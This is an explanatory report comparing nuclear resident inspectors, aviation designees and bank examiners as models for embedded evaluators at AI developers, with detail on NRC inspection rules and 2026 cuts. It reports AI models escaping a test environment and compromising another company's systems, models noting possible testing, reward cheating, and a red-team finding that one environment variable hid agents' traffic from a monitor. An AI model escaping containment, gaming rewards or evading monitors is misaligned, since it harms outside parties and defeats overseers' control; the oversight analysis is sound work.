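# Nuclear resident inspectors and aviation designees as precedents for embedded AI oversight

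## Four ways to place an overseer inside a firm

Embedded oversight is oversight by people who work inside a firm over a long period, with access close to an employee's. Governments have relied on it for decades in industries where a mistake can hurt many people and an occasional visitor would see too little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating power reactor, and bank supervisors keep staff at the largest banks. American meat plants may slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

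In 2026 frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to open their offices in a similar way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised in September to give outside evaluators desks and access badges, as Ough reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), and OpenAI followed with its own pilot. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would send in government evaluators. The embedded evaluators now at AI developers are outside assessors who have employee-like access by agreement, not by law, and they work for neither the firm nor the state. Nuclear power, aviation, banking and the Navy had to choose earlier who should employ the overseer, and they chose differently.

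A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who works full time at one site. Each US nuclear plant has at least two, according to the NRC's backgrounder on the programme, and the agency has about 150, including those at fuel plants and construction sites. They read the control room's logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from plant employees. They report their findings to the plant's operators and to their managers at the NRC, which decides whether to take enforcement action.

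The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but leaves much of the work to designees, who are people or organisations outside the agency that it authorises to make official findings on its behalf. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) scheme, a manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees, whom it pays to make certification findings under the FAA's authority. A unit member might decide, for instance, whether test results meet the regulations. The FAA supervises the unit and keeps some findings for its own engineers.

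Resident bank examiners, like the NRC's inspectors, work for the government. Their employer is a supervisor such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that oversees national banks, and each examiner works continuously, or nearly so, at one large bank. The OCC maintains a constant presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. Much of what an examiner looks at is other people's judgement, such as how the bank measures its risks or what its managers do with bad news.

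Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It posts field representatives to the laboratories and shipyards that do its work, and they report to its headquarters. The office is an unusual regulator because it also directs the design of the reactors and buys them, so its representatives act for the customer as well as overseeing safety.

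| Model | Employer | Who pays | Workplace | Right of access | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC, which recovers most of its budget through fees on the firms it licenses | An office at one plant | Federal regulation, which grants the same access as a regular plant employee has | The NRC, by order; the inspector alone cannot |
| FAA designee (ODA unit member) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's offices and factories | An employee's access, under procedures that the FAA approves | The unit member can withhold a finding; the FAA can withhold or suspend a certificate |
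| Resident bank examiner | A supervisor such as the OCC | The supervisor; the OCC lives mainly on charges to banks | One large bank | Federal statute, which opens all the bank's affairs to examination | The supervisor, by a cease-and-desist order; the examiner alone cannot |
| Naval Reactors field representative | The federal government | The federal government, from money Congress votes | Contractors' laboratories and shipyards | The programme's position as customer and, at its laboratories, as owner | The programme, as safety authority and customer |

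The column on pay needs a qualification. Industry money supports the NRC and the OCC, so nuclear plants and banks do in a sense pay for their own inspection. But the law compels the payment, and a plant manager who dislikes a resident's findings has no say over that resident's salary, whereas a company with an ODA does have a say over its unit members' salaries. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, asks whether outside checkers are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", even when they work in its building. An ODA unit member fails both parts of that test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a similar condition, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

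The last column distinguishes the power to observe from the power to stop work. A resident inspector or bank examiner identifies problems on site, and an agency elsewhere decides whether to halt anything. Today's evaluators at AI developers have no such agency behind them, and according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they can only observe and warn. The same paper treats any power to stop work as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

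### What closeness buys, and what it costs

The main argument for stationing an overseer on site is that they learn more about what happens there. Before the NRC had residents, its inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors on the new resident programme. They spent the rest preparing inspections and writing them up. A resident is there when a pump fails at the weekend, and a worried technician can find them without making a telephone call.

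AI already has its own example. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, removed the label and hid the agents' traffic from the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only query the finished model over the internet would have had little chance of finding it.

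Closeness also invites capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the firm's interests. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery. An examiner may hope for a job at the bank. A resident who has eaten with the plant's staff for six years may come to accept their explanation of why a valve leaks, and a unit member may know that a whole aircraft programme is waiting for one signature.

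A remedy for one of these pressures does little about the others. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work at institutions they have supervised, which addresses the prospect of a job offer but not the effect of daily contact with staff. The NRC limits familiarity by allowing residents to stay at a plant for no more than seven years, but this removes the inspector who knows the plant best. Charnock and colleagues, who want continuous assessment at AI developers, accept that long proximity could weaken an evaluator's independence. They suggest that others from the evaluator's organisation who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

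A further drawback is that people behave differently in front of an inspector, which affects the information the inspector gets. Staff may tell an evaluator in the corridor what they have never told their managers, or they may censor themselves and move awkward conversations to a channel the evaluator cannot read. Charnock and colleagues expect some of both. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether employees believe it is safe to speak up, which giving an evaluator access does not ensure.

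### Delegating, inspecting and approving

Delegation means that a regulator authorises someone outside it to make official findings on its behalf. This goes further than relying on a firm's data, which every regulator does. When a nuclear plant tests its own pumps, the NRC reads the results and draws the conclusion about safety itself. When an ODA unit member finds that a part complies, that finding has the same legal effect as one made by the FAA. Delegation is attractive because the people who understand a new aircraft best mostly work for the company that designed it.

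Delegation and capture can look alike from outside, since the firm may end up judging itself under both. But delegation is a documented, dated decision that the regulator can withdraw, while capture happens without anyone deciding on it. An agency can delegate a great deal without being captured if it checks its delegates rigorously, and an inspector with no delegates can still become too lenient with the firm.

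Inspection and approval differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. Work under inspection continues unless someone steps in, whereas work that needs approval may not lawfully proceed without a favourable finding. The NRC does both through different people. Residents inspect, while others at the agency approve plant-specific changes, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* explains. ODA unit members spend much of their time approving. Meat inspectors combine features of both roles, since they observe ongoing work but the line stops if they are absent.

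Approvers and inspectors also face different pressures. Every day that an approver hesitates costs the firm money, and everyone there knows who is causing the delay. An inspector who stays quiet costs the firm nothing, so inspectors are tempted to overlook problems or rate them as minor. Evaluators embedded at AI developers currently only inspect. The bills before Congress would add a power to block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would give that decision to the Commerce Secretary, and the on-site evaluators would supply the test results.

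### What there is to watch at an AI developer

An overseer can watch four parts of an AI developer's work. The first is training, in which the company adjusts a model on large clusters of computers and, in the later stages, rewards it for succeeding at set tasks. A badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. The second is internal use, in which staff use models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, often before the public has access to them. The third is testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the fourth is releasing some of them.

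Outside evaluators have mostly worked near the end of that sequence, and much of the risk comes earlier. During one stage of training of OpenAI's model o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues cite this rise as a reason to examine models during training. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught that incident. Apollo Research sells evaluations and has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it, because the models did the damage during development, before there was any release to approve.

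### What each kind of evidence can show

There are several kinds of evidence on how well the four models work. Rules are the easiest to find, but they show what a legislature or an agency intended and rather little about what happens day to day. Even the intention can be unclear. The NRC's backgrounder describes residents as "discouraged" from social activities that involve plant employees, while *A Day in the Life of an NRC Resident Inspector*, an illustrated booklet about the same job, says they cannot socialise with those employees at all. Neither document shows how often residents socialise with plant employees in practice. Promises by AI developers need the same caution. OpenAI's chief executive offered evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive.

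Accident inquiries reveal much more about practice. Investigators with legal powers can obtain emails and question witnesses, and can often establish who knew what on which day, so an inquiry is the best source on how an on-site overseer missed something. But inquiries follow accidents, so they leave out cases such as a crack that a resident noticed in time, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A handful of inquiries can show how an oversight model fails, but not how often.

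One might estimate frequency from an operating record, and Naval Reactors has a long one. But much of that record is secret, and the programme that ran the reactors compiled most of the public part.

Statistical studies can estimate the average effect of an inspection, or of changing who pays the inspector, if firms were assigned to each treatment nearly at random. Otherwise the comparison is misleading, because regulators send more inspectors to worse firms. The method also needs enough events to count, so it suits injuries and pollution readings better than reactor accidents, which are rare. And because every operating US nuclear plant has resident inspectors, there are no current US plants without them to compare against.

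Surveys and interviews can show whether overseers feel pressure to go easy on the firm, which the other sources mostly miss. Many reports of pressure are a bad sign, but few reports are harder to interpret, because the overseers could be independent or could have stopped noticing the pressure. An audit can help by checking what overseers said against the files, if the files are complete.

Pilots show that embedded oversight is feasible, and they are nearly all the direct evidence we have on AI developers. METR's three weeks at Anthropic established that an outsider can work on a developer's internal systems and find real flaws. It is less certain how far the public can check such work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence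 they found most informative. Developers also choose when to hold a voluntary review, and may be more willing to do so when they expect a good result. The pilots provide very little evidence about capture so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot with six people inside OpenAI, whereas the NRC requires inspectors to leave a plant after seven years.

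## How the NRC's resident inspectors work

The United States tried resident inspection five years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which helped spread it to every plant. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a two-year trial with two inspectors, each covering two nearby sites. Inspectors who only travelled to plants saw so little of them that they had to place "considerable confidence in records", as the NRC's staff later put it. The plants kept those records themselves. The Commission, the panel of up to five members that heads the NRC, adopted resident inspection in 1977, and twenty inspectors started work at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

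The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 at first slowed the programme. The NRC had wanted 49 residents in place by the end of that September but managed 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the emergency. It then planned for 157 inspectors at 86 sites within another year, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents. GAO, Congress's auditor, supported the expansion in *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), but wrote that residents should complement the inspectors based in the regions, not replace them. The NRC's 2026 overhaul has reopened that question.

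### The right to be there

Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 C.F.R. 50.70) is the legal basis for a resident inspector's presence in a plant. It requires every licensee (the company that holds a plant's licence) to let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. According to the text on FindLaw, current as of January 2025, the licensee must also provide a rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heat, light, electrical outlets and cleaning. About 250 square feet is enough for a site with one reactor. The NRC supplies its own furniture and communication equipment. The office must have "both visual and acoustic privacy", which matters when an employee comes in to report a problem that a manager wants to keep quiet.

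Once resident inspectors have identified themselves and met the rules on security, radiation and personal safety, the licensee must give them the same "immediate unfettered access" that regular employees have. At power reactors, the licensee must also ensure that employees and contractors do not tell others on site that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

Licensees and the NRC could still disagree about what "immediate" access meant. One licensee told the agency that an inspector who arrived unannounced at night might have to wait while it called in an escort, and described the delay as minor. The NRC's regional offices were concerned, and its lawyers issued guidance on the phrase. Evaluators inside AI developers have to negotiate such points with the company, including access at night.

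### Who the inspectors are and whom they answer to

The two residents at a site are usually a senior inspector and a more junior colleague. Before fully qualifying them, the NRC assesses how well they can apply their training to situations they are likely to meet at a plant. After that, it requires refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they oversee.

The seven-year limit on a posting is one of several rules meant to keep residents independent of the plant. Another, a federal ethics rule, bars NRC inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on a list the agency keeps, which includes the owners of nuclear plants.

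Residents report to a branch in one of four regional offices, which recruits, trains and manages them. One branch in the Midwest, for example, handles Davis-Besse, Perry, Fermi and Dresden, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, which describes the agency's structure after a reorganisation in 2026. The four regional heads now report to the director of that new office, and no one who works for the plant is in this chain of command. The region makes routine decisions about a plant and passes harder ones up to the director, which the NRC expects will make oversight more consistent.

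### A week at the plant

A resident inspector starts most days in the control room, reading the logs from the night shift, checking the panels for alarms and out-of-service equipment, and asking the operators about anything unexplained. The resident then attends the plant's status meeting to listen as managers go through the day's work and its problems.

After the meeting, the resident turns to the corrective-action records. Workers file a report when they notice something wrong, from a dripping valve to a missed signature, and a plant accumulates thousands of these a year. The resident skims the new ones each day for serious problems and small faults that recur.

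Residents spend their remaining hours on inspections that follow written procedures. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director for operations, King (2026), reviewed the full list of procedures and proposed shortening it. For example, when one of two emergency pumps is out for maintenance, the resident does a walkdown of the other, following its pipes through the building to check that each valve and breaker is in the right position. The route passes through several rooms, so the resident can also check them for fire hazards such as a propped-open fire door.

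On Wednesday operators test an emergency diesel generator. The resident watches, then compares the readings with the limits in the plant's licence. On Thursday engineers conclude that a corroded support can still do its job until the next shutdown, and the resident reads their reasoning and perhaps goes to look at the support. One evening that week, or on Sunday morning, the resident comes in unannounced to see how the plant runs when the managers are away.

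Most weeks differ from this routine. When a storm is forecast, the resident checks the flood barriers, and if the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the resident goes to the control room to find out why. Every 18 to 24 months the plant shuts down to refuel, hundreds of contractors arrive, and there is far more work than two people can watch.

### Sampling, and the specialists who visit

Two resident inspectors cannot check everything, even in a quiet week, so the NRC's baseline inspection programme, the minimum that every operating plant receives, relies on samples. The programme divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones, which range from preventing the faults that start accidents to keeping out saboteurs. Procedures for each area set how many items inspectors must examine. For instance, residents have had to look at between 16 and 24 fire areas a year. They choose the items partly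 by using risk models, which estimate how much each system contributes to the chance of a serious accident.

Before the overhaul, a typical site with two reactors received about 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year. That is roughly one person's working year, shared among the residents and visiting inspectors. The licensee remains responsible for everything the inspectors don't look at. A clean inspection report therefore means that the NRC found nothing significant in its sample. How much it implies about the rest of the plant depends on whether the plant's own staff find and report problems, which is why residents read so many of the staff's reports. Under the revised programme, they will follow up only seven to nine selected issues in depth each year, at about twelve hours each, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure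 Changes*.

Visiting specialists cover subjects that a generalist cannot. The regional offices employ experts in areas such as electrical systems, fire protection, radiation and physical security, as well as examiners who license the control room operators. The largest visits have been engineering inspections. In each four-year cycle, a plant received one visit by a team of six, budgeted at 490 hours, and three narrower visits of 210 hours each, for an average of 280 hours a year. These teams look for design errors, which may go unnoticed for decades in a safety system that has never had to operate. A resident can walk past a pump every day without noticing that someone miscalculated its water supply decades ago. Visitors may also question conditions that people on site have become used to, which matters in the Davis-Besse case.

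The NRC's own figures suggest that residents do better with another kind of problem. King reviewed ten years of findings about how plants identify and fix their own faults. Of the 972 findings, 12 rated above the lowest level of seriousness, and none of those 12 came from the team that visited every two years to examine this subject. Residents and regional inspectors had found these failures during ordinary work or while following up single issues. This supports having people on site, at least for problems that show up in daily operations. It has less bearing on hidden design errors, because a count of findings leaves out problems that nobody found.

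### The cut of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved the largest change to the inspection programme since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000. King's plan reduced the yearly inspection hours at a typical site by 38%. Part of that reduction had already happened in July 2025, when the staff told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the average.

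| Part of the baseline programme | Hours a year before | Hours a year in King's plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Performance data, corrective action and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The residents lose five of their procedures, which covered flood protection, heat exchangers, the effectiveness of maintenance, plant modifications, and the accuracy of the performance data licensees report. King wrote that most had revealed few problems, and moved their most important parts into the remaining procedures. A resident can still inspect a flood barrier, but as part of a bad-weather or equipment check.

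The Commission changed the plan in two places. King had proposed replacing the engineering visits with a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the Commission made it every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That cuts engineering inspection from 280 hours a year to about 58. The chairman, Ho Nieh, suggested the three-year interval because he thought inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures when needed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. The Commission also kept the corrective-action team that King wanted to abolish, though with two members instead of four and a visit every three years. With these two changes, the total in the table falls to about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42%. The NRC still gives the figure as 38%, and Obadina and Siwy describe the engineering hours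 saved as available for more important oversight.

Residents spend 232 fewer hours on their own procedures and take on some of the specialists' work instead. King expected them to spend 40 to 80 hours a year helping with engineering inspections, assuming one visit a year, and another 60 hours on subjects such as emergency planning, security and operator training. They would use the remaining time to cover for absent colleagues and join extra inspections at plants with problems. The Commission told the staff to train residents for these tasks. It also wants regional inspectors to learn licensing work, because the agency is moving resources from oversight to licensing. The 1979 auditors wanted residents to supplement the regional specialists, but the new programme uses residents partly to replace them.

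In a less visible change, inspectors will now write up a problem of very low significance only if it had some actual impact, such as making a safety system unavailable. If it only might have caused trouble later, they will treat it as minor and leave it out of the public report, though the licensee must still fix it. King argued that the old test was too subjective and that different inspectors had classed similar problems differently. The official who signed for the Midwest region refused to concur with the paper, and King acknowledged a formal dissent about this change. The change probably matters most for resident inspectors, because many of the weaknesses they notice by being at the plant every day have not yet done any harm.

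### Whether the record justifies less inspection

The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer while inspection has hardly shrunk. Events that could have been steps towards a serious accident fell by about 60% in 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, and the average yearly number of findings above the lowest rating has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Inspection hours fell by only 7% over the whole period. The NRC (2026) announced that the change would, in Nieh's words, "right-size" its oversight, and that at least two residents would stay at every operating plant.

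The improvement is real, although King noted a slight recent rise in shutdowns and attributed some of the fall in findings to revised security thresholds. Every plant in those statistics was inspected at the old level, so the statistics cannot show how plants would perform with a third less inspection. King credited the trend to better equipment and maintenance, and conceded that nobody could calculate from it how many hours of inspection are enough. The same paper lists among the drawbacks that inspectors may miss some hidden problems without large teams and may be slower to spot early signs of decline.

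The case is weakest for engineering. King judged that the existing visits worked well but wanted to change them because they took so much of everyone's time. The NRC was due to review their effectiveness after January 2027, at the end of their first four-year cycle. The Commission suspended that review and ordered a review of the replacement instead, so the NRC will drop the old visits before finishing its planned evaluation of them.

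### Executive Order 14300 and the agency's independence

Congress set up the NRC as an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms, so that safety decisions would not depend on who was president. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the agency to rewrite its regulations, meet deadlines for reviewing new reactors and reorganise itself. Section 5(g), on inspection, directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". A separate order that year brought the rules of independent agencies under White House review, and a final rule the NRC issued in October 2026 has a section on that review. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

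Critics say the NRC no longer acts independently. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, focused on security. The NRC has run mock attacks on every plant every three years, but after the current round it will watch exercises that the licensees run themselves. In the Union's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the new exercises to professional wrestling and pointed out that the industry's trade association had lobbied for the change for years. Some NRC staff were also uneasy. They told Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, that they saw the reorganisation as a bureaucratic and political change more than a change to their daily work.

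The NRC's defenders can point out that Congress asked for much of this first. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) recounts that the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, added efficiency to the agency's mission and required it to report on how to improve inspections. The Commission also departed from its staff's plan in both directions, which suggests it was not simply following instructions. But the order clearly influenced the staff. The first advantage King listed for the new programme was that it met the intent of the act and the order to reduce regulatory burden, and a later one was that it responded to the industry's wish for less oversight. The documents don't show whether the commissioners would have voted the same way without the order.

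The order has changed little for the residents so far. They have kept their offices and their minimum of two per site. The NRC itself has changed a good deal. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, though that total covers all kinds of jobs. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight, which would apply to existing plants. The Commission has also decided that its staff can make most future changes to the inspection programme without a vote. King left open whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

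Morgan Lewis, a law firm with a nuclear practice, expected the new procedures to take effect in the next inspection cycle, so there are no results yet. The staff's assessment is due in December 2028. The Commission has told them they may readjust the programme if they see "a significant decline in safety performance", but it did not define what would count as one. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, asked Nieh what threshold would make the agency restore a requirement it had dropped. Any threshold based on serious events would be slow to work, because such events are rare and a plant can deteriorate for years before it has one.

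## How an inspection finding leads to a response at a US reactor

An inspector's discovery has few consequences for a plant until the NRC decides how serious it is. Since April 2000 the agency has made that decision under the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), its system for inspecting reactors, rating what inspectors find and choosing a response. The ROP replaced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, in which NRC managers graded each plant on broad areas of its work. When proposing the 2026 cuts, King recalled that critics thought those grades inconsistent and highly subjective, and could not see how the NRC had reached them. The agency designed the ROP so that outsiders could follow how a fault leads to a rating and the rating to a response.

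### What the NRC rates

The ROP has seven cornerstones. Initiating events are the upsets, such as a loss of outside power, that could start an accident, and mitigating systems are the pumps and generators that must respond to one. Barrier integrity concerns the cladding around the fuel, the coolant system and the containment building, which hold radioactive material in. The fourth cornerstone is emergency preparedness. Two more deal with workers' and the public's exposure to radiation, and the seventh, physical protection, deals with intruders and sabotage.

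The NRC rates plants using performance indicators and inspection findings. The indicators are figures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, that licensees send in every quarter. Reporting them is voluntary, according to the NRC's *Plant Summaries*, and Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) puts their number at nearly two dozen. Each indicator or finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. The NRC chose the colour thresholds so that it could use indicators and findings together. Indicators now rarely rise above green, so a plant's rating depends heavily on what inspectors find. King reported that the average number of indicators above green each year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

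### From a fault to a colour

Suppose an emergency pump fails a test. The NRC rates the failure only if it can trace it to a performance deficiency. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines this as the licensee failing to meet a requirement or its own standard when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the lapse. Here the deficiency might be a poor maintenance procedure that caused the pump to fail. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, it gets no colour rating, however dangerous it was, but the NRC may respond in another way, such as by changing its rules.

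The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. Until May 2026 inspectors used a general set of questions and a list of examples. In March 2026 the Commission approved a stricter test, based on actual impact, that is part of the rating procedures. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding, and a minor one gets no colour. The NRC can also drop an issue when the rules are ambiguous, the problem could not be rated worse than green, and settling it would take too much staff time.

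The inspector then screens the finding against set criteria. Most findings are rated green and go no further. Staff who disagree with the result, perhaps because they think a minor problem deserves a green finding, need a review board's agreement and a headquarters director's approval, according to the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026). This requirement should make ratings more uniform, but it leaves residents less room to act on their own knowledge of a plant.

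If a finding is not rated green, a senior reactor analyst, one of the NRC's risk specialists, estimates how much it raised the chance of a serious accident. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's core. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year means one such accident, on average, in 100,000 years of operation. Analysts calculate this frequency with a model of the plant that combines equipment failure rates and likely operator errors. The NRC (2020) says it has benchmarked its own models against the licensees' models. The finding's colour depends on how much it raised the frequency above the plant's normal level.

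| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | More than 1 and up to 10 in a million | Low |
| Yellow | More than 10 and up to 100 in a million | Moderate |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | High |

The NRC also uses limits ten times stricter for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

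An invented example shows the arithmetic. A maintenance error disables a backup pump, and while the pump is out, the plant's core damage frequency is higher by 2 in 100,000 per year. The outage lasts 90 days, including the repair, which is about a quarter of a year:

0.00002 × 90/365 ≈ 0.000005

The error therefore added about 5 in a million, which makes the finding white. An outage of 18 days or less would have made it green, and one of more than half a year would have made it yellow. A licensee may get a better colour by showing that the pump broke later than the NRC thinks, so both sides have good reason to dispute the date.

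Some findings do not suit this method. The NRC drew on regulatory limits to set the boundaries for public radiation exposure, because its risk models generally could not handle the subject. For other such findings, staff can use the criteria in the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*. Evaluators at AI developers would need to rely on judgement in this way for almost all their findings, because there is no accepted counterpart to core damage frequency for problems such as a gap in the monitoring of AI agents.

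A panel of four managers decides on any colour above green. According to the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), one manager comes from the office responsible for the inspection, and the others represent the inspection programme, the technical specialists and the enforcement office. Before they meet, a second analyst reviews the risk estimate. The panel gives the finding a preliminary colour, and the licensee can respond in writing or at a public conference. If it does neither, a preliminary white, yellow or red becomes final. If it responds, the staff consider the new information before deciding the final colour, and the licensee can then appeal. The NRC aims to issue the final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem.

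The panel offers some protection against capture, because residents, who may grow close to a plant's staff, do not set the serious ratings. But residents usually make the first judgement, and if they treat a problem as minor, the panel never sees it.

### From a colour to a response

The Action Matrix is a table that links a plant's colours to the NRC's response. This version is shortened from the one in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (revised May 2026).

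| Column | What puts a plant there | Supplemental inspection | Other NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green inputs, or white findings that the licensee identified | None | None |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other white inputs | Procedure 95001, a review of the licensee's analysis of the causes and its corrective action | A regional manager meets the licensee |
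| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | Procedure 95002, which adds an independent check on how far the problem extends | The head of the region meets senior managers |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | Procedure 95003, a broad review that includes safety culture | The Commission meets senior managers, normally within six months; the NRC may issue orders |
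| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Oversight moves to a process for plants in shutdown | A shutdown order |

Plants in columns 2 to 4 receive these inspections on top of the baseline programme. A plant stays in its column until it satisfies the inspectors, even if the faulty equipment has been working again for months. The NRC charges the licensee for the inspectors' time, so a worse colour costs the licensee money even without a fine.

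A single red finding, like the one the NRC issued over the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in Ohio, is enough to put a reactor in column 4. The licensee must then draw up an improvement plan, and the NRC expects it to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture. The NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records the licensee's promises and the actions it must complete before leaving the column. The NRC can also demand information or issue orders, including an order to shut down the reactor.

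A plant enters column 5 only if the NRC judges that the licensee's performance is unacceptable, for example because its managers have repeatedly failed to stop serious problems from recurring. No number of red findings puts a plant there automatically. The NRC generally expects a plant to have been through column 4 first, but does not require it. Once the NRC judges performance unacceptable, it issues a shutdown order. The matrix also allows the NRC to use its legal powers at any time, so it can respond to an immediate danger without waiting for a process that may take 255 days to rate one finding.

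The NRC mostly imposes fines through a separate process called traditional enforcement, which covers violations that were deliberate, obstructed the regulator or had actual safety consequences. It gives these violations a severity level from I, the worst, to IV, and can impose a civil penalty. If a maintenance worker falsifies a test record, the NRC can punish the falsification and separately rate the missed test by colour, but only the colour affects the plant's column. The NRC normally issues neither a fine nor a formal notice for a violation that comes with a green finding if the licensee meets certain conditions, such as correcting the violation.

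### Recent ratings and looser rules

Few reactors now leave column 1. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of its 95 reactors in column 1, five in column 2 and none higher. Gavrilas (2025), King's predecessor, wrote in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that only two plants had moved into column 3 since 2016. Figures from before 2023 are not quite comparable, because findings then counted for at least four quarters, whereas they now stop counting once the plant passes its supplemental inspection.

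Serious findings, meaning those rated above green, are also rare. Gavrilas counted 84 in the ten years to 2024, or about eight a year across all US plants.

About 65% of the 84 serious findings emerged through obvious equipment trouble, inspections after events, follow-up of licensees' own reports, or residents' in-depth reviews of selected problems. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation protection. The residents' routine equipment checks and the large engineering visits therefore produced few or none. Those inspections may add little, as the case for cutting them assumes, or they may catch problems before they become serious. If a resident notices within days that a valve is in the wrong position, the equipment is out of service only briefly, and the finding may well be rated green and so left out of the count.

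In January 2026 the Commission approved changes that make a plant less likely to move up from the lower columns. White findings that licensees identify themselves no longer count towards the column, although the NRC still reviews the correction in a smaller inspection. Gavrilas estimated that roughly a fifth of white findings in the previous decade might have qualified. The change rewards licensees for looking for faults before an accident reveals them. She acknowledged that it could hide a decline and lead to disputes over who deserved credit for identifying a fault.

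Plants also no longer move to column 3 for accumulating white findings. Previously, three in one performance area, such as reactor safety, were enough. Gavrilas argued that each white finding should bring a response suited to its own low risk, and said that no plant had reached column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. But *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* said this record might mean the rule was working as intended. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature while the rest of the overhaul was unfinished. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), only two of the five commissioners approved the whole package.

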